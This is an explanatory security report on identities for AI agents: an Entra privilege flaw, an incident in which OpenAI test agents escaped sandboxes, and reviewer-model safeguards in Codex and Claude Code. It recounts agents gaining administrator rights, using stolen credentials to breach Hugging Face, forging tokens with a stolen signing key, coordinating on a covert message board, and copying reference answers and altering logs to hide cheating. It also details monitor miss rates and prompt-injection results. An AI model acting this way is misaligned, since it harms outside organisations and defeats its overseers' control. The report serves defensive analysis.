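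### The Agent ID Administrator flaw

Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role for people who manage agents. According to the documentation, the role covered only agent records. In February 2026, researchers at the security firm Silverfort found that someone with the role could also take over programs unrelated to agents.

Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* explains that the Agent ID Administrator role let its holder become the owner of any application's service principal in the tenant. An owner can add a credential and sign in as that application, with all its permissions. In Silverfort's test, an account with only this role took over an application that had the Global Administrator role. Entra refused the same change of ownership for application registrations.

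Silverfort gives this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Silverfort finds the flaw |
| 1 March | It reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| 26 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| 4 April | Silverfort can no longer reproduce it |
| 9 April | Microsoft confirms that the fix has reached all customers |

The role can no longer change the owners of service principals that do not belong to agents, and Microsoft paid Silverfort a bounty. Silverfort published its findings on 23 April, according to SC Media's *Microsoft patches Entra ID bug that let AI agents escalate privileges*. That headline is misleading, because the flaw was in a role for administrators and exploiting it did not require an AI agent.

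Few companies had assigned the role when Silverfort checked its customers' tenants, which limited the immediate danger. But about 99% of those tenants had at least one highly privileged program that an attacker could have taken over. Slightly more than half of the tenants used agent identities, and almost half of that group had over 100 of them, so more companies would probably have needed the role in time. The role was also easy to assign carelessly, because Microsoft marked it as privileged in its documentation but not on the administration screen.

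Silverfort attributes the flaw to agent identities being a kind of service principal. The role included permission to change the owners of agents, and Entra apparently did not check strictly enough that the service principal being changed belonged to an agent. Silverfort inferred this from outside Microsoft, but it fits the evidence, since the flaw affected service principals, the record type that agents share with ordinary programs, and not application registrations.

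Because Microsoft built agents from existing record types, sign-in rules, logs and recovery after deletion were already available, and administrators knew how to use them. But according to Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026), Agent ID also inherits many of the same opportunities for abuse as the older application model because it follows that model closely.

Old rules can also fail to cover new kinds of identity. According to a clarification in the documentation change log, a Conditional Access rule for "all users" does not apply to agents' user accounts, even though these are a type of user account. An administrator who wrote such a rule years ago might reasonably assume that it covers them. When a company adds a class of identity to its directory, it needs to test each important rule to see whether permissions meant for the new class also apply to existing classes, and whether existing restrictions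 apply to the new class.

### User, agent or task

Entra gives a lasting identity to each agent. The insurer could also let the agent use the adjuster's identity, or create a new identity for every claim. If the agent handles 60 claims a day on 250 working days, the choices compare like this:

| Identity attaches to | New records in a year | What the log can establish | What the insurer can switch off |
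|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0 | The adjuster's account was used | The adjuster's whole account |
| The agent | 1 | The claims agent acted | The claims agent |
| The task | 15,000 | The agent acted on one particular claim | Work on that claim |

If the agent uses the adjuster's identity, no new records are needed, but the agent is impersonating her, and nobody could stop it without also locking her out. An identity for each task gives the most detail and suits some agents. Semperis, a security company, notes that software may create an agent for one task and then destroy it.

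A sponsor responsible for 15,000 identities a year will not review them individually, so the sponsor field would be filled in but mean very little. Microsoft itself expects companies to have thousands or even millions of agents and concludes that people cannot oversee them one by one. Automation can remove expired records, but it cannot decide whether the insurer should still have a claims agent, a single decision that needs only one record.

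Entra's limits also make task identities impractical. When a service creates agent identities with its own permissions, each blueprint can have 250, and a deleted identity counts towards the total for another 30 days unless someone removes it permanently. Without such removals, a blueprint could supply only this many new identities a day over the long run:

250 ÷ 30 ≈ 8

The claims agent would need 60.

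A task can be traced without having its own identity. The delegated token for claim 4417 already connects the adjuster, the agent and the claim, and it expires without leaving anything for a sponsor to manage. Entra provides the subject and the actor, but its permissions usually describe a type of access, such as reading the user's calendar, so the insurer's own services would have to enforce the limit to one claim. Microsoft (2026) has partly addressed this limitation by extending temporary privileged access to AI agents, in a preview announced in November.

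The records are also harder to follow than one would expect from the design. Microsoft says that the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach data in its services, list agent identities as applications and agents' user accounts as users. An investigator has to compare these logs with the sign-in logs to find out which entries came from agents.

The insurer also has to decide how many separate identities its agents need. The household and motor claims agents may run the same software, but they should have separate identities if the insurer might need to stop one and keep the other running. Hundreds of copies of the household agent can share an identity if they have the same permissions and sponsor and the log also includes a number for each run.

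Amazon's AgentCore Identity, a service for agents that use Amazon's cloud, also gives each agent an identity, but it stores credentials under a pair of agent and user. When an adjuster lets the claims agent use her account with an outside service, AgentCore stores the token under that agent and that adjuster. Only that agent can retrieve it, and only while working for her. With 2 agents and 10 adjusters, the insurer could have 20 stored tokens for one outside service, but it would need to make someone responsible for only 2 agent identities.

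## Agents with a shared credential: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Copies of one agent can reasonably share an identity, but in the spring of 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shared one credential among many of its research workloads (separate jobs that train or test models). The workloads used it for an internal service that supplied software. Starting with that credential, agents under test gained administrator rights over the service. In July, after OpenAI had withdrawn the credential, agents reached the internet by another route, used access tokens that people had exposed publicly, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

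Three accounts cover the incident. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. Their agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and everything after 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for most facts about its credentials.

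### A test with impossible tasks

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, closed environments with no direct internet access, and switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing such work. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use its own installation of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog.

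About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, according to Wijk and colleagues. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. Persistence mattered because some of the tasks were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

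| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another on the package service, and one uses an exposed Hugging Face token |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and use six exposed Hugging Face tokens |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the package service |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to the test, which they allow to continue |
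| 4–6 July | The service fails; OpenAI discovers the takeover, rebuilds the service and removes the shared credential from new workloads |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
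| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related calls starts OpenAI's response |
| 20 July | OpenAI removes 22 administrator accounts that agents had made, and connects its own investigation with Hugging Face's |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

### From a shared credential to administrator rights

Agents had written files to the package service by 20 April, and on 8 May one tried and failed to reach the internet through it. Agents then began using the service as a message board. On 12 May one of them needed a file it could not reach, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note on the service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI reports that they did this with the shared credential and without exploiting any vulnerability. Its timeline calls this a "reader"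 credential, yet agents could leave messages with it. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes but had given them all access to the same package service.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a flaw in the service that gave the shared credential administrator access. They quickly created two administrator accounts. Like the account that Costello created in ServiceNow, these would have kept working even if the agents had lost the shared credential. The agents kept control for over a week, until their own traffic brought the service down.

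OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Responders did not find an unauthorised account and other changes that required administrator access until after the service failed. OpenAI then took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version without the shared credential.

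### Other people's credentials

The rebuilt service had other flaws that nobody knew about, and within two days agents had used one to reach the internet. They also set up a new message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack began with the credentials of 14 human users, which an agent found on 10 July in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. The agent confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the credentials on the board for other agents. Wijk and colleagues mention only two working credentials. They published without seeing OpenAI's report and relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, so OpenAI's count of 14 is probably more accurate.

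The agents combined the users' credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to reach its production systems, where they found Hugging Face's own credentials. These gave them access to parts of its private network, cloud accounts, code and staff messaging. The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets and copied four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after reaching the first worker, they had administrator-level access in several groups of machines.

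OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They had already used exposed credentials to get past much smaller obstacles. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used someone's public Hugging Face token just to look for a missing file. In July, according to Wijk and colleagues, one agent noted that the message board had no rule against using some cloud credentials outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. A person who finds a credential may choose not to try it, but a company cannot assume that an agent with an unfinished task will show the same restraint.

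The accounts differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could disguise cheating on tasks they believed impossible. Neither account suggests that the agents were trying to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

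### How the companies traced the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and revoked the affected credentials, but on 16 July it still did not know which model or operator was responsible. Like Drift's, the stolen tokens identified their owners and not the intruder.

Hugging Face met a second identity problem during its investigation. It first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, Hugging Face says, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". A provider can tell from an API key which customer is calling, but not whether that customer is studying an attack or carrying one out. Hugging Face completed the analysis by running a freely available model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

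OpenAI's response began separately on 19 July, when its monitoring tool reported unusual identity-related API calls by roles associated with the package service. The calls came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems and had no visible connection with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a central store, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created another administrator account.

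The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that the company had already replaced two during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, but neither could identify the agents until they compared credentials.

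### Whether separate credentials would have contained it

Giving each workload its own credential, instead of a shared one, would have made several stages of the attack easier to trace but would not have contained it.

| Stage | What the agents relied on | Likely effect of a separate credential for each workload |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from May | Permission to leave material on a common service | Identifies each writer; stops the messages only if the credential is also narrow |
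| Administrator rights, 26 June | A flaw that upgraded an ordinary credential | Identifies the workload that used the flaw |
| Internet access, 8–9 July | Different flaws in the rebuilt service | Little |
| Hugging Face, 10–13 July | Users' exposed tokens, then Hugging Face's own credentials | None, because the agents did not present OpenAI's credentials there |
| Administrator rights again, 13 and 19 July | The package service's stolen signing key | None, because a thief with that key can forge new tokens |

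OpenAI's repair provides a rough test of whether the shared credential explains the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July. The credential therefore cannot explain the attack, though it may have helped earlier agents develop the habits behind it. OpenAI found that improvised communication between agents became more serious during the research model's training.

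However, OpenAI does not describe giving each workload its own credential after the shared one was removed, and agents could use parts of the rebuilt service anonymously. On 9 July they obtained anonymous tokens valid for a year. Refusing unidentified requests would have made the service harder to abuse and its logs more useful. But the agents had a legitimate need for packages, so each would have held a valid credential and could probably have reached the same flaws with it.

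### What better identities could have changed

Attribution would have improved most clearly, because each log entry could have identified a single workload. Wijk and colleagues had to match messages on the board with transcripts to find out which agents had written them. Faster attribution would not have solved every problem, though, because on 27 June OpenAI's staff already knew which test was responsible and let it run.

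The agents could not reliably identify one another either, because any agent could post under any name on the message board. On 13 July one accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign important messages with private keys. By the end of the day at least 19 had published matching public keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that a message came from whichever agent had first claimed a name with that key, but not which agent that was, because no trusted party had registered the names. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

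Narrower permissions would have removed some of the agents' opportunities. A credential that could only download packages would have blocked the simplest form of the message board. At Hugging Face, one worker's account could read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to groups of machines, and an agent used that secret to reach far beyond the worker. Another agent took a different worker's temporary credentials, which covered only that worker and its own machine, and Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempt to read more. The software flaw had let agents into both workers, so the difference in damage came from the permissions.

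The 14 users could also have limited the risk by using tokens that expired early or were read-only. Read-only tokens would have prevented agents from publishing harmful datasets under those users' names, although agents were also trying to open their own accounts.

The evidence on revocation is more mixed. When Hugging Face revoked its credentials, the remaining agents lost access, and one reported to the board that its token no longer worked. But Wijk and colleagues found that activity had already dropped sharply after many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, apparently for an unrelated reason.

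OpenAI faced a harder task because agents had stolen the key the package service used to sign its tokens. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and made themselves a new administrator token. Deleting the 22 administrator accounts could not prevent that. A company in this position has to replace the signing key and stop accepting anything signed with the old one.

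Better identity records would probably have helped most by allowing earlier detection. Agents created administrator accounts on 26 June, and OpenAI did not find an unauthorised account until 5 July. A workload that downloads packages never needs to create an administrator account. An alert for every administrator account that no named employee had requested would have come nine days earlier and been harder to dismiss than a report of unusual network traffic. The imaginary insurer could apply the same rule to its claims agent, which has no reason to create any account.

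### What identities could not have changed

Separate identities and more precise credentials give limited protection when the service that checks them has unknown flaws. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities in the package service.

They also do not change what a model tries to do. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the research model for some of this behaviour. In one case an agent got into the place where a task's reference answer was stored, copied it and received full credit. Agents probed systems outside their task more often over the part of training that OpenAI examined. During the ExploitGym tests, agents that worked longer on harder tasks were more likely to join the message board.

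In a later experiment, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software that its products use, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. The July tests lacked those instructions and software, as well as the reviewer model that OpenAI later found would have flagged many of the agents' actions. The result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI's own testing, but the size of the reduction suggests that the test conditions mattered at least as much as the credentials. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

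### Remedies from July to November

After the July attack, OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment. Its August plan puts high-risk workloads in isolated virtual machines, blocks direct and indirect routes to the internet, and adds a second, independent layer of network controls. It also sets a common standard for monitoring, which includes IAM activity. The plan does not list a separate credential for each workload. Containment was more urgent, given how the attack unfolded, but any service that workloads still share will need to identify which workload is calling it.

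The plan also changes how staff respond to alerts. Automated monitors check the models' written reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a strong reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI improved its searches after learning what the agents had done.

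In August OpenAI also announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had judged that an unreleased model, Astra, presented a critical cybersecurity risk, and its own policy called for a pause at that level.

A second pause followed in the autumn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The August changes had evidently not closed every route. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning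 run on a frontier model. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results.)

OpenAI then moved frontier training to environments without live internet access and set its strongest models to look for ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that these models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI therefore could not rely on any one barrier. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

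The November measures also include a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the halt system fails. Stopping the model goes further than revoking a credential, because an agent that has only lost a token can look for another. The system requires a complete record of running jobs, so OpenAI needs some form of identity for each job, even one with no credential of its own.

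The 35 seconds start only after a person decides to stop a job or an automatic rule triggers the stop. A faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June. On 19 July it could have helped only if responders had decided sooner, because agents were reading secrets within three hours of the alert.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the European response

The attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. In July it disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* reports that the models used techniques as basic as exploiting weak passwords. Stronger authentication could have blocked that kind of entry without anyone having to find an unknown flaw first. Meta has also disclosed that models reached real organisations during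 evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Reuters said Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

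## Models that approve other models' actions: automatic review in coding agents

OpenAI ran the July tests without auto-review, a safeguard it offers its customers in which a second model decides whether an agent's riskier actions may run. Auto-review is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar feature called auto mode. In both, a reviewer model gives approvals that the programmer would otherwise have to give. Codex users have to choose auto-review, whereas auto mode is now normally the default for new Claude Code sessions.

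Both companies wanted to reduce approval fatigue, and Anthropic has measured it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, each tester was shown one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The reviewer model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers.

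### Which actions reach the reviewer

Codex works in a sandbox. By default it can change files only in the project's folder and cannot use the network. Actions within those limits run without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that go to the reviewer, all of which would otherwise have made Codex stop and ask the user:

- running a command outside the sandbox
- making a network request that the sandbox blocks
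- changing a file outside the permitted folders
- using an outside tool whose settings require approval
- visiting a new website

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 actions inside OpenAI to illustrate how often actions are reviewed and refused. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user.

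Claude Code applies fixed rules first. If the user or the company has written a rule that allows or forbids an action, that rule usually determines whether the action runs. Most read-only actions and edits within the project's folder also run without review. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

If the fixed rules allow an action, neither reviewer checks it, even if it is harmful. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", a rule that permits almost anything a program can do. Auto mode suspends rules this broad while it is on.

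### What the reviewer reads and answers

| | Codex auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the proposed action | The user's messages, most tool calls, the project's instruction file and the proposed action |
| What it does not read | The agent's hidden reasoning | The agent's own prose and the results of tool calls |
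| Possible answers | Approve or deny, with a reason | Allow or block, usually with the name of the rule that applied |
| If no answer arrives | The action does not run | The action does not run |
| After repeated refusals | Codex stops the turn after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |

The Claude Code column describes reviews that the program itself requests. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the review as part of the agent's ordinary model requests.

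Codex's reviewer also rates the risk of each action and how clearly the user authorised it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low- and medium-risk actions can run if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses anything it rates as critical.

The designs differ mainly in whether the reviewer reads tool results, such as the text of a web page that the agent has opened. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that removing tool results keeps text written by strangers away from the reviewer. Removing the agent's prose stops the agent from arguing for its own request. But the reviewer then cannot always check the facts. If the agent asks to cancel job 123, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up. Codex's reviewer can check such things and look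 up missing information, but it may read the same misleading text as the agent.

The imaginary insurer must also decide whether its payment reviewer reads the invoice. Anthropic has partly solved this problem for one kind of fact. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work and tells the reviewer what it found. The insurer's payment service could likewise look up the claim and the account on the policy, and send the reviewer those facts instead of the whole invoice.

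### When the reviewer fails

Codex and Claude Code both refuse an action if the reviewer gives no usable answer. Codex does so when the review cannot start, when it takes too long, or when it returns a reply that Codex cannot read. Claude Code also refuses an action if its connection to the server breaks before the verdict arrives. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout does not prove the action was unsafe. If the reviewer rejects the action, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route.

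This is the right default, but it means that if the insurer's reviewer is down for an afternoon, no claims get paid. Staff will want an emergency route, and that route should require approval from a named person. If payments went through without review whenever the reviewer failed, anyone who could make it fail could avoid review.

Users can override some refusals. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a refused action. The reviewer takes her approval into account when it checks the action again, but can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. In Claude Code, a user can clear many blocks by naming the exact action in her next message. She cannot clear a block on sending secrets to an outside party this way, so she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

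### Authority without a key

A reviewer may have almost no access of its own. *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, a note on the code of an early version of Codex's reviewer, describes it as having read-only access and no way to request more. But when the reviewer approves a command, Codex runs that command outside the sandbox, where it can reach files and networks it couldn't reach before. Because the reviewer can allow actions that would otherwise be blocked, the insurer should protect the reviewer's account accordingly. *How do AI judge models change the security model?*, from NHIMG, an industry group concerned with non-human identities, similarly recommends treating a judge model as a "privileged control path".

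Finance departments have long handled this kind of authority with separation of duties. The clerk who prepares a payment may not approve it, so making a false payment takes either two dishonest people or one who deceives the other. Trębacz and colleagues give a related reason for using a separate reviewer. Training rewards the main agent for finishing the user's task, so the agent may treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer's only job is to judge the request.

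Code review follows the same principle. Claude Code's reviewer normally blocks the agent from approving its own pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) or merging one that no human has approved. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its maintainers. The author and the approver are still different, but if the maintainer used an agent to write the change, she may be the only person who has looked at it.

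Separating two models achieves less than separating two people, because a second person has their own judgement and their own job to lose. A reviewer may be the same model as the agent, running under different instructions. The early Codex reviewer fell back to the agent's model when its preferred one was unavailable, and Claude Code's reviewer can do the same. Separate identities do not make the two judgements independent. Material that misleads one copy of a model may well mislead the other, even if the reviewer has no bias towards its own model's work.

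### An approval for one payment

Codex and Claude Code can keep a verdict inside the program that requested it. The insurer's payment service is a separate system outside the review, so the approval it receives must include proof of the verdict. No deployed standard defines what such an approval must contain, and NHIMG acknowledges that there is "no universal standard for this yet". The design below is therefore inferred from how signed tokens work rather than from established practice.

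Suppose the claims agent asks to pay £340 on claim 4417, and the reviewer approves at 10:02. The approval would contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What the payment service can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Payment reviewer, version 6 | A verdict from an unknown or withdrawn version |
| Action | Fingerprint of "claims agent pays £340 to the account on the policy for claim 4417" | A different amount, payee, claim or agent |
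| Policy | Payment rules, version 12 | A verdict under rules that no longer apply |
| Verdict | Approved | Anything else |
| Expiry | 10:07 | A late request |
| Approval number | A number that the reviewer never repeats | A second use |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the full text of the action, and any change to the text produces a different code. The reviewer's service then signs all the fields together:

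signature = Sign(reviewer's private key, all six fields)

When the payment request arrives, the payment service checks the signature and recalculates the fingerprint from the payment it is about to make. If the agent has changed £340 to £430 since the review, the fingerprints differ and the service rejects the request.

Without a signature, the approval would be only the word "approved" in a field of the request. Any program that can send a payment request, including the agent, can write that word. The insurer would be accepting a statement as proof, the same mistake ServiceNow made with email addresses.

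A signature alone is not enough either. If the signed text is only "claim 4417 approved", the agent can get approval for £340 and then attach it to a request for £480. The fingerprint prevents this, but the agent could still send the original request twice, and the insurer would pay £680. To stop the second payment, the service has to record each approval number and refuse any it has already accepted.

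All of these checks fail if the agent can produce the approval itself. This could happen if the insurer stored the reviewer's signing key where the agent's program could read it. In July, agents at OpenAI used a stolen signing key to make their own administrator token. The key should stay in a separate service that signs only the reviewer's decisions. The records that the reviewer relies on also need protection from the agent. Claude Code's reviewer blocks the agent from writing to session transcripts, which include information that the program uses for its own checks. OpenAI found that models in the July tests sometimes tried to alter their message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders, although no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

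The coding agents already apply parts of this design. A user's override in Codex covers only the exact action that the reviewer refused and allows one retry in the same context. Claude Code can refuse an action if another program has changed the action's details since the review.

The version fields matter because the model behind a reviewer changes. Anthropic first used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for auto mode and now uses Sonnet 5 by default, and a user can select another model. Suppose the insurer installs version 6 of its reviewer on Monday morning and learns on Wednesday night that this version overlooks changed bank accounts. If the agent paid 60 claims a day, the insurer must recheck 180 payments. It can find them by version number, and the payment service can refuse any unused approvals from version 6.

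### Who sets the reviewer's rules

Anyone who can edit the reviewer's policy can in effect approve actions in advance. Claude Code therefore ignores auto mode rules in a project's own settings files. Anthropic explains that a downloaded project could otherwise come with its own permissions. But the reviewer does read the project's general instruction file, so a company should control changes to that file as carefully as changes to the policy.

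Companies can set rules centrally in both products. In Claude Code, a programmer's personal exception can override one of her company's "soft" refusals but not a "hard" one. In Codex, the company's policy takes precedence over the user's. OpenAI (2026) describes running Codex for its own staff with settings that they cannot override and logs that can include each approval decision.

The insurer should apply separation of duties here too. If the developer responsible for the claims agent could also rewrite the payment rules, she could get the agent's payments approved without changing the reviewer.

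### Whose permission counts

A reviewer often has to judge whether the user agreed to an action. Anthropic examined cases in which its reviewer had let a dangerous action through. It found that in most of them the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

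When an agent gives a task to a sub-agent, its instructions appear where the user's messages would normally be, so every task looks as if the user had authorised it. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before handing it over, while the reviewer can still tell that the agent chose it.

A model may be confident about who is speaking and still be wrong. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five models that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the bare claim, but when the researchers asked them to design a test of it, three later accepted it because of the user's technical answers. Two of those three denied that this gave the user new privileges, and the third still refused to reveal secrets. The experiment was staged, so it shows that the error can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

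A reviewer's mistaken belief about who is speaking could have larger effects, because the action goes ahead once the reviewer approves it. A model's belief does not authenticate the speaker, and Abbas and Xu conclude that proof of identity has to come from a component outside the model. At the insurer, the delegated token establishes that the adjuster assigned the claim. A message that her manager has approved an exception should not count as approval unless the manager has signed in and approved it.

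### Published error rates

Most of the available figures come from the two companies that make these systems. Their results are not directly comparable because the companies tested different actions in different ways.

| Maker | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Approved 99.1% |
| OpenAI | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its task | Refused 90.3% |
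| OpenAI | Artificial prompt injections of three kinds | Refused 99.3% |
| OpenAI | The hard version of a monitoring benchmark | Refused at least one action in 96.1% of cases |
| Anthropic | 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents | Wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Anthropic | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its task | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |

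The 99.1% measures convenience, not safety, because Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with users' approvals, and users approve nearly everything. The 99.3% falls to 90.2% when the test includes other kinds of attack, such as destroying data, although the researchers consider most of the additional misses not very serious.

Anthropic calls its 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is the most informative figure in the table because it comes from real cases, though there were only 52 of them, of which about nine were missed. The rate reflects a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic's reviewer starts with a quick check that missed only 6.6% of these cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. It then runs a slower check on whatever the quick one flags, which removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions.

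Later results are better. The safety firm Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial cases, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also paid another firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injections against both products. In auto mode, three Claude models each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review, 5.83% succeeded. The Claude result is weak evidence for Anthropic's reviewer, because the latest Claude models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% without one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate without review was 19.03%, but that setting also removed the sandbox, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reviewer. OpenAI had released a new version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

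BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich with a much worse result than the companies reported. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%. The test used routine jobs, such as deleting old files and cancelling work on a shared system, and varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage a mistake could do. The agent ran on an older model, Sonnet 4.6, and another Claude model did most of the labelling, with some human checks. The result still fits Anthropic's own finding that its reviewer has the most difficulty judging how far the user's consent extends.

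Reviewers can also be deliberately misled, as OpenAI's testers found with auto-review. The company does not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees.

### The test on the July attack

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ran auto-review on records of some of the agents' work. It reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and does not say how many runs it tested or how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged. The number of harmless actions flagged matters because a reviewer that objected to nearly everything would be useless in practice, even though it would also flag most dangerous actions.

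A recording also cannot show how the agents would have reacted to refusals. Codex stops an agent's turn after three refusals in a row, so early refusals might have ended the attack and prevented most of the later actions in the record. In that respect the test may understate the benefit. But the agents were persistent and shared what they learned, so after a refusal they might have tried other routes, and one that the reviewer approved could have been enough for all of them.

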